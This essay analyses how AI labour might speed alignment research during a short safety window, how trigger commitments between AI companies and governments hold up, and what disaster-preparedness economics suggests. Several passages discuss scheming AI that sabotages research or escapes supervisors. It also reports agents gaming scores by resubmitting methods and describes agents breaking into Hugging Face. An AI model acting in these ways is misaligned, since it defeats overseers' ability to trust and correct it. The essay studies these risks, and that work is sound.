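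Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for checking other research. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, or study the internals of the models that do the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If it does, humans will have to make more of those advances themselves, perhaps before the window opens.

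### Schemers and shortages

All this becomes harder if the AI systems are scheming, that is, deliberately working against their developers to gain power. They might sabotage research or hold back their best ideas. Carlsmith thinks the first systems good enough for the job may not scheme, especially if they arrive soon and resemble the models available when he wrote the essay, which he thought very unlikely to be scheming. People might also detect scheming and train it away.

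If neither works, people could still try to get useful research from schemers. They would need checks that reliably catch sabotage, ways to make the systems do their best, and controls that stop the systems from escaping or manipulating their supervisors. Carlsmith finds this prospect frightening and would accept it only as a temporary measure, mainly for research that people can test. He would rather look for a different plan, such as slowing down.

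He takes more ordinary failures just as seriously. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. Getting AI to do any job well also takes a lot of tedious work on tools, interfaces and training. And a company might have everything else it needs but give the work too little time or computing power. People can deal with much of this before the window opens, which isn't true of scheming by a model that nobody has trained yet.

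How much a period with roughly human-level AI would help is disputed. Readers argued about it in the comments on *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay against building superintelligence. One critic said that a three-year window would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely, because people could study human-level systems and use them for research. Another put the chance at about 35 percent that AI doesn't scheme until after it surpasses human experts, stays at that level for a decent amount of time, and successfully takes over alignment work from people.

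A defender of the essay replied that people who plan to make the most of the window are too sure of what it will look like, and that they are relying on many separate long shots that might all fail for the same reason. Another participant compared the problem to raising a dragon in a city. What the owners learn while the dragon is young and harmless has to work the first time they apply it to a grown dragon that can burn the city down, whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up.

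The dragon argument is a good reason not to assume that AI labour will succeed. But more time and research should still make a correct first attempt more likely, because they allow better experiments on weak systems. The argument is strongest against plans in which AI researchers make quick progress on current models and nobody checks whether the results apply to stronger ones.

### What automated researchers could do in 2026

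*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley) tested AI on problems where a score shows whether a fix has worked. The ten failures it covered included deception, falling for jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to train the failure out of a small model, tried them, and shared their results. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

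The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a fix, and they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding chips, while the researchers earned $150.

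The comparison favours the agents because the humans had one attempt and couldn't revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but these agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection.

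In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's score on an automated behaviour test to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The test covered only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

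Waiting for training already limited the agents in the main experiment. The five agents had at most 240 working hours between them over 48 hours, so their 150 attempts took no more than 1.6 hours each on average. Training took about half an hour of that, so even an agent that thought infinitely fast could have worked only about three times as quickly.

Waiting would matter more for harder problems. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If one trial takes two days, a usable month allows only 15 consecutive trials, however quickly AI can propose the next one.

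AI did much worse when it had no score to aim for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

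They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses were similar to the human researchers' own. But the agents gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of reconsidering the approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

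Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues found much the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. More time and money would probably have helped little in this experiment, because the agents didn't use what they had.

OpenAI's September 2026 claim to have built an "automated research intern" fits this pattern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people still decide what needs to be done and give the agents limited pieces of it. OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays, but eWeek points out that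 this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

None of these results measures f directly, but they suggest that f is already high for problems with a quick, reliable score and much lower for open-ended research. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a planner shouldn't assume that today's weaknesses will last until the window opens. Better models may have better judgement, but long experiments and negotiations between governments probably won't get much shorter, and people will still need time to decide whether to trust the results.

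### Preparing for AI labour

Preparation should mostly aim to shrink the part of the work that AI can't speed up, because that part limits overall progress. If AI already does 90 percent of the work 50 times faster in the three-month window, doubling the AI's speed would add about two units of value, while raising the share it can speed up from 90 to 95 percent would add 18.

One way to do this is to automate parts of safety work now, as some researchers recommend. They distinguish between automating research itself, including coming up with ideas, and automating a process that humans have already designed. AI can already generate many tests of a model's behaviour, search for attacks that get past its safeguards, and produce difficult cases for a monitor. A company that has set up such a pipeline can switch it to a new model and get better safety work on the day the model arrives.

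The people who recommend this expect later AI systems to replace almost everything in today's pipelines, but they think the pipelines are still worth building because a head start of a few months lets each model help make the next one safe. This is an example of preparation that is valuable despite its short half-life. Most of its value comes from cutting the mobilization lag. With fast AI labour, cutting the lag by a month is worth about 25 units in the three-month window.

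Clear problem statements should also become more valuable, particularly when they come with good tests. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked towards a single benchmark, their fixes didn't carry over to other tests, so they gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each failure. Someone had to choose and validate those benchmarks. Once a safety problem has several good tests, AI can try hundreds of solutions in days.

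Writing down possible solutions seems less useful, though some advocates of automation suggest that researchers should spend much of their time now on detailed project proposals for AI to carry out later. When Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, the two groups did about equally well. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had enough ideas but lacked the judgement to keep working on good ones. It may therefore be better to write down what would count as a solution, and what evidence should make a researcher give up on an approach, than to suggest what to try.

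Ways of checking research done by AI are probably the most important preparation, because they help with both mistakes and sabotage. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended accepting a draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything. People could test an AI reviewer in advance on a collection of strong papers, weak papers and papers with hidden faults, to see which ones it accepts. The collection would need to stay private, or later models might learn the answers in training.

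Reserved computing power gains value too, since it can run both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments. More chips allow many experiments to run at once, though they won't make a two-day experiment finish sooner. Chen and colleagues also suggest training AI to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers can save long experiments for the most promising ideas.

Preparation loses value when AI will soon do the same work quickly and cheaply, and people can easily check the results. This applies to routine engineering, large batches of short experiments, and fixes for failures that already have good benchmarks. If AI can match a month of such work in an afternoon, doing it early saves only an afternoon. Such work keeps its value if people need it to use the first powerful systems safely, or if it trains the people who will supervise those systems.

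This reasoning can make researchers doubt their own projects. One researcher in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, worried that AI would soon do much of that work faster and that nobody would strictly need it before then. Practical ways to use early systems safely seemed like a better choice, as did conceptual work that AI could build on. For example, humans might define what makes a good explanation of a model's behaviour, then leave AI to search for explanations that meet the definition.

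The same researcher nevertheless favoured a mixed portfolio, fairly similar to what people would choose if they ignored automation. Good concepts are hard to develop without some experiments, and doing a job by hand may teach people how to automate it. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do first are also unreliable. Before seeing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators what would happen, and nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. The agents fixed all but one. A funder who had trusted those forecasts would have paid people to prepare the part of the work that AI could already do.

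## Deciding which agreements to settle in advance

Even if AI systems do most of the safety research, companies and governments will still have to reach agreements with one another. They can settle terms before the safety window opens by making trigger commitments, which are promises to take a stated action when a stated condition is met. For instance, three AI companies might promise to all stop training if any of their models tries to copy itself out of a data centre. Or they could wait and negotiate a response if that happens.

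One reason to agree early is that companies and governments may still accept a limit on the leader while nobody knows who will be ahead. Agreeing early also saves time during the safety window, since bargaining then may use up most of it.

Terms agreed in advance may not suit the situation in which they are needed. A 2023 rule about what a chatbot may tell its users would not have helped with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The company or country that takes the lead may also withdraw from the agreement, since it has the most to lose from restraint and the others may have little power to stop it.

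### Why sincere promises get broken

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a well-meaning government may not keep its word. Suppose a government announces that it won't protect houses built on a flood plain. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need a dam. But once the houses are there, building a dam is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build the houses. The government's plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan when made but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected happens.

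A company that promises to pause AI development can have less reason to keep the promise when the time comes. Much of the benefit comes early, because rivals may hold back, worried employees may stay and legislators may be less eager to intervene. By the time the conditions for pausing are met, the company has already had those benefits, and pausing mostly brings disadvantages. Even if its executives were sincere, rivals who foresee this problem will discount the promise from the start.

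Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and wanted the rules to be slow to change. They suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years. That delay would outlast many possible safety windows, which helps if the existing rule is good but could be disastrous if it is bad.

Another difficulty is that governments find it harder to agree on terms when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, as the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). The terms will matter for years, so each side has reason to hold out for better ones. The same expectation makes an agreement easier to enforce once it is reached, because a government that cheats would lose years of cooperation.

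A six-month agreement between AI companies is hardly worth a long fight over terms, but a company that cheats has little future cooperation to lose. An agreement on who will control superintelligence may be difficult both to negotiate and to enforce. The stakes are enormous, so everyone bargains hard, and whoever builds superintelligence first may never need the others' cooperation again.

### How much time bargaining needs

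A second invented example compares the two approaches. Suppose a trigger commitment is honoured with probability h. Without one, the parties start bargaining at the beginning of the usable window, U, and take τ months on average to agree. If the time they take is exponentially distributed, so that their chance of agreeing in the next month never changes, the chance that they agree before the window closes is

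1 − e^(−U/τ)

Bargaining is likelier than the early commitment to deliver when this is greater than h, which means

U > τ × ln(1/(1 − h))

With h = 0.5 and τ = 12, the break-even point is 8.3 usable months. The two months of lag in the main invented case bring it to a window of 10.3 months. Other guesses give these break-even points, in usable months:

| Chance that the early commitment is honoured | Bargaining takes 6 months on average | 12 months | 24 months |
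|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 75% | 8.3 | 16.6 | 33.3 |
| 90% | 13.8 | 27.6 | 55.3 |

If bargaining takes 12 months on average, it has an 8 percent chance of succeeding in a three-month window, 57 percent in a 12-month window and 94 percent in a 36-month window. Short windows therefore favour preparing agreements in advance, as is commonly believed, as long as people are reasonably likely to keep them.

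The formula favours bargaining because it counts an agreement reached on the last day as a success. If we instead count the months an agreement is in force, bargaining provides an average of 3.2 months in the 12-month window, while a commitment with an even chance of being honoured provides five. The break-even point then rises from 8.3 usable months to 19.1. Under the original formula, it falls from 8.3 to 6.1 if the early terms fit poorly and achieve only 80 percent as much as terms written at the time.

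The formula also treats h and τ as fixed. But h should probably fall as the window gets longer, because the leader has more chances to withdraw. The value of τ could also vary, since a frightening incident could lead the parties to agree within days or to blame each other for months.

People can also do both, making an early commitment and bargaining if it fails. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance of some agreement in the 12-month window is 78 percent. That chance drops to 67 percent if the commitment is broken halfway through the usable window and bargaining starts only then. It would drop further if the broken commitment made the parties trust each other less.

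### What became of the commitments

Holden Karnofsky argued for trigger commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must delay the model until safeguards are in place to stop people from using it that way. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does.

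Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

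The unclear tests are an example of terms that were set early and fit badly. The argument about competitors looks more like time inconsistency, because anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not stop. The promise lasted 29 months. No outsider could veto the change, so Anthropic could withdraw the promise without breaking it.

Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after the 2026 break-ins, so companies may act without a binding promise. But each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and the pauses lasted only weeks.

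In a September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day. Both companies said that evaluators should be free to publish their findings. Yet the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, though it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

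Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access 33 days after the pledge (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators objected to such commercial ties.

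OpenAI took 65 days to name its first embedded evaluators. On November 16, it listed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Transluce has six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different and weaker commitment, the White House accord. His criticism seems fair, although the pilot may yet lead to fuller access.

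Six technology companies signed that accord on September 29. It fits on a single page (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

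Some of these steps had no dates until December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards and aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027. In early December it was too soon to say whether they would keep these commitments.

In September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed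 on AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled, and it is unclear whether the channel was working by early December. The US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the summit.

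These cases are far too few to estimate h. But the promise that would have required the greatest sacrifice disappeared, while promises of access and communication survived, sometimes in a weaker form. None of the surviving promises has yet required a company or country to give up a lead. A planner should probably assume a much lower h for a promise to pause than for a promise to give evaluators access.

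### How computing power weakens an agreement over time

Even an agreement that both sides keep may become harder to sustain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research and keep adding chips. One country is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch the paused leader, because it progresses mostly by picking up the leader's ideas, and there are fewer left to pick up as it gets closer.

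Computing power doubles every six months in this example, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. The time it needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and to 5.7 months after two years, even though neither side's models have changed. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the programme and respond.

If inspectors have a chance m per month of finding a secret programme, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1 for an open race or for cheating and being caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. As w shrinks, the countries need more inspection to keep the chance that high, but they won't spend more on it than the 1.5 units they gain by cooperating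 instead of racing. In Gan's example, they reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when catching up takes 6.9 months.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
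| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Each month the leader takes to restart shortens the agreement's life by about four months, so it is valuable to settle beforehand what counts as proof of cheating and who may order a response. Cheaper inspection would matter most in a long window. The agreement in Gan's basic example lasts 18.9 months, which is long enough for a pause that starts when a three-month window opens but too short for one that has to last through a 36-month window. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years, would have to last more than three times as long as Gan's example.

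Gan chose the numbers for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. A country that overtakes a paused leader might also gain little. In his simulation, the leader still reaches the final level first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. Even when inspection is strict enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it.

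The results also depend on the leader being willing to restart. In Gan's simulation, an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and at the basic inspection cost the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The specific months are therefore much less reliable than the general point that a country has less time to respond to cheating if both sides keep adding chips.

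### Terms that help an agreement last

A trigger works best when outsiders can observe it. Deciding whether a model has reached a level of capability can take weeks, as it did with Astra. A confirmed break-in or a training run above a certain size is harder to dispute, but may be a poor guide to danger. One compromise is for an observable event to start an automatic pause of perhaps two weeks, and for evaluators to decide whether to extend it.

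The evaluators need access and should have no financial stake in the answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if companies give them too little access or ignore their findings. In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may tell the public that OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A trigger commitment could go further by counting such a refusal as meeting the condition.

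Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*).

Penalties large enough to deter a breach are hard to arrange. One guess is that each day of delay costs a leading company a billion dollars, in which case ignoring a 30-day pause would save it $30 billion. If auditors would catch 60 percent of such breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion. No company is likely to deposit that much voluntarily, so a government would have to impose the penalty. Existing law already creates some pressure. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney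 general said that 80 incidents had shown a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Companies could instead promise to pause only for as long as their main rivals do too. This answers Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, and it rewards each company for complying, because its rivals hold back as well. But if one company withdraws, all the others are released from their promises, so each company has to be able to check on the others.

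A notice period is another way to make withdrawal harder. If the period is six months, a company that gives notice on the first day of the window stays bound for all of a three-month window, but for only half of a 12-month window and a sixth of a 36-month one. Agreements meant for long windows therefore also need scheduled reviews, so that the parties can correct bad terms together before anyone wants to leave. Gan's model suggests timing the reviews by how long a rival would need to catch up, since that can change without any visible sign.

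By Fearon's argument, an expiry date makes an agreement easier to reach because each side risks less by accepting imperfect terms. But if the agreement lapses in the middle of the window, the parties have to bargain again at the worst time. Renewing it automatically unless a party objects would avoid some of this bargaining, and the notice period could apply to objections too.

Parties that can't agree on limits may still agree on smaller things, such as an incident channel, shared definitions, inspection procedures or a standard contract for evaluators. These take longer to set up than one might expect. Anthropic's 33 days and OpenAI's 65 are both longer than the one usable month in the hypothetical three-month window.

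If having such templates ready cut the average bargaining time from 12 months to six, the chance of an agreement would rise from 8 to 15 percent in the three-month window, from 57 to 81 percent in the 12-month window, and from 94 to nearly 100 percent in the 36-month window. Like a higher absorption rate, templates help most in medium-length windows. They are also fairly safe to settle early, since a leader gains little by abandoning a standard contract or a telephone line.

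### Signs that an agreement is failing

An agreement can fail well before anyone openly breaks it. The contract may be weaker than the public promise, as when OpenAI's promise of employee-level access became access "based on what each evaluation needs". A company may raise a threshold just as its models approach it, or let a deadline pass without explanation. Evaluators may report that they couldn't examine what they had been promised.

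The White House accord is easy to test early, because each company should be able to name its auditor and say whether its board committee has met by the end of January. The US–China channel can be tested by checking whether both governments have named the officials who will answer and sent a trial message. Parties to other agreements could create a test by promising something small now, such as reporting minor incidents to each other within 48 hours. A company that misses those deadlines will probably not stop a training run when the trigger is met.

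A planner who sees such signs should lower h and prepare to bargain. If h falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example with a 12-month average, the break-even point drops from 8.3 usable months to 3.5, so draft terms and a list of negotiators become worth having for much shorter windows.

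## What disaster spending shows about warning time and preparation

Contract templates, monitoring tools and trained supervisors all cost money before anyone knows how much they will help. Nobody has measured the return on such spending or how much an extra month of safety window adds. For floods, storms and earthquakes, economists have estimated both the return on early spending and the benefit of longer warnings. Their studies test some of the reasoning that a funder has to rely on, although it would be a mistake to apply their numbers directly to AI.

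### What a dollar spent early returns

*Mitigation Saves* (2020), by the US National Institute of Building Sciences, estimates how much people save in the long run for each dollar they spend on protecting buildings and infrastructure. The savings come from avoiding repairs, living expenses for people who have to move out, lost business and, for some measures, deaths and injuries.

| Dollars saved per dollar spent | Following current building codes | Exceeding the codes | Strengthening old buildings | Strengthening utilities and roads | Federal grants |
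|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Hurricane surge | – | 7 | – | – | – |
| Wind | 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Earthquake | 12 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Wildfire | – | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Overall | 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

In the bottom row, building protection in from the start returns 11 dollars per dollar spent, and adding it later returns four. The figures for individual hazards don't support using this gap as an argument for preparing early. Strengthening old buildings does slightly better than the codes against earthquakes and equally well against river floods. Its overall return is low mainly because nearly half of the $520 billion cost would go to protecting homes from wildfire, which returns only two dollars per dollar spent. Without wildfire, the overall return would be about six.

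These are averages, and the next dollar usually returns less. For new homes in hurricane areas, the Institute assumed that builders would keep adding protection beyond the codes as long as each step saved more than it cost. The average return up to that point is about five dollars per dollar spent. A builder who added another step because of this average could lose money on it.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses spending records instead of engineering estimates to compare US government spending on preparedness in each county with later disaster damage there, allowing for lasting differences between counties and nationwide changes from year to year. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1 percent higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 percent lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so a 1 percent increase in spending,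 or $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar spent.

The statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 alone gives this figure a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra warn that the figure is an average, and that the best project the government does not yet fund would return somewhat less. If the same percentage relationship held at higher spending, doubling the budget would cut the return on the next dollar to about $3.40.

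They then added the benefits in later cycles, which brought the total to about $15 per dollar. That step assumes 4 percent interest and a 6 percent yearly loss of value, which is close to an estimate for physical capital in US manufacturing and implies a half-life of more than 11 years. With a half-life of three years, the same formula gives $3.80, and with the invented case's half-life of 12 months, it gives about 40 cents. The formula also assumes that disasters recur, whereas a safety window opens once.

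These ratios all compare spending early with not spending at all, but a funder deciding how much to hold in reserve has to compare spending early with spending the same money later. A return of $7.37 on preparedness favours preparing only if a dollar kept for the response would do less good. Healy and Malhotra didn't measure that, and they say it is difficult to work out the best balance between preparedness and relief. Their results therefore can't be used to set the retained value, q, in the simple model.

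The Institute lists the return on business continuity plans and the wisdom of cutting budgets for government warning systems as open questions. Unfortunately, plans and warning systems resemble preparation for AI much more closely than stronger roofs do.

### Why governments spend so little on it

Between 1985 and 2004, the US government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparing for natural disasters and $3.05 billion on relief. Healy and Malhotra think voters are part of the reason for the gap. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimate that each extra vote took $27,000 of relief, and they found that preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

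Voters may fail to reward preparedness spending because they prefer money they receive themselves to benefits they share with everyone else. They rewarded disaster relief only when it was paid to individuals, and ignored relief that went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Timing doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Preparedness may pay off only after the politicians responsible have left office, but voters didn't reward even the projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

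Most spending on AI safety, whether before or during the window, pays for shared benefits. If American voters treat AI as they treated disasters, a politician would gain few votes from an evaluation programme today or an emergency research programme later. Politicians would then have little electoral reason to spend generously even in a crisis, when people often expect governments to make up for earlier neglect.

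There is also evidence that voters are less short-sighted than this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who think legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both studies could be right if voters want preparedness but don't notice when they get it. Advocates could then help by showing legislators that the support exists and by publicising the work once it is under way. Under either explanation, philanthropic funders are well placed to pay for preparation that governments neglect, because they don't need votes.

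### How the benefit of a warning grows with its length

People often cite the Global Commission on Adaptation for the claim that 24 hours' notice of a storm or heatwave can cut the damage by 30 percent, and the World Meteorological Organization repeats it in *Climate Adaptation Summit*. PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts* traces the claim through a 2012 World Bank study to what appears to be its source, a curve in Day's *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation* (1970). Day was estimating flood damage to urban homes in a single American river basin, the Susquehanna, so his curve doesn't apply to heatwaves. PreventionWeb advises against using the statistic at all.

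Even for floods, 30 percent may be higher than usual. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter on flood warnings, *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), uses a generic version of the curve as a maximum to check whether planners' expected savings are reasonable.

The shape of Day's curve is more useful than its height. Hallegatte's *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses in developing countries* reports that the damage reduction approaches 35 percent with more than 36 hours of warning. The first 24 hours therefore prevent about 30 percent of the damage, and the next 12 prevent only about 5 percent.

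The curve probably flattens because people run out of things to move. Hallegatte cites a German study in which a third of flood damage to homes was to contents that people could have carried upstairs or taken away. Once they have moved those, more hours of warning don't help much, because only earlier building work can protect the walls and floors. The movable share was 80 percent in manufacturing and 10 percent in infrastructure, so the savings presumably level off at a much higher point for a factory than for a road. The maximum saving for floods in general is also unsettled, since another study Hallegatte cites found savings of more than 50 percent with 48 hours' warning.

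The benefit of tornado warnings levels off much sooner. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) covers tornadoes in the contiguous United States from 1986 to 2002. Warnings cut injuries by more than 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but longer lead times did not reduce them further.

Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* reports that Simmons and Sutter didn't know how the victims had died, so they couldn't tell whether the extra minutes had failed to help or had caused deaths. Simmons worried that people with more time might get into their cars, where a tornado is much more likely to kill them than at home. A survey described in Science News Explores' *Twisters* suggests that frightened homeowners would try to do this. The longest-lasting tornadoes may also explain part of the pattern,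 if they both give forecasters more time to issue a warning and kill more people.

Hallegatte's estimate shows how much the value of a warning system depends on its other uses. Bringing weather services in developing countries up to European standards would cost about $1 billion a year and return $4 billion to $36 billion. But $3 billion to $30 billion of that comes from better everyday planning in farming, energy and other businesses. The lives and property saved in disasters are worth only $1 billion to $5.5 billion, so at the low end, disaster warnings alone would barely cover the system's cost.

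### Why warnings and preparation need each other

Flood engineers calculate usable time much as in the simple model. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers starts with the longest physically possible warning and subtracts the time people take to recognise the threat and react. It then tells planners to count only the benefits of specific actions that people can complete in the remaining time with the resources they have.

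The best evidence on what happens without such actions comes from Germany. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* (Kreibich, Hudson and Merz, 2021) analysed interviews about 4,468 household losses from floods between 2002 and 2013. It matched households that received a warning with households that did not but were similar in other ways, including water depth and earlier precautions, and compared their losses.

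A warning of at least an hour made no significant difference to losses, even when it contained helpful information. But households that had that much warning and said they had known what to do lost about €3,800 less in contents and €10,000 less in damage to the building. Both savings are a little over a fifth of the average loss. The result for contents held up under all five matching methods, while the result for buildings was statistically significant in three.

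Earlier preparation seems to have helped people know what to do. Those who had taken many precautions were 29 percentage points more likely to know what to do than those who had taken none. This is a correlation, and careful people may both take precautions and react well. The study may also miss some of the benefit of preparation, because the interviewers spoke only to households that had lost something, which excluded anyone who had prepared well enough to lose nothing.

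The German results fit the idea that some preparation multiplies the value of later work. *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* gives a British formula for flood warnings that multiplies the damage people could avoid in theory by the share of people who get a warning in time, the share who are available to act, and two factors for how well households respond.

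If each of these four factors is 65 percent, together they leave 18 percent of the possible benefit, which would reduce the 35 percent at the top of Day's curve to about 6 percent. These inputs are invented, but one study cited by Hallegatte found that warnings and the actions they prompted did save 6 percent. A few ordinary weaknesses together can therefore account for most of the gap between a warning's possible and actual benefit.

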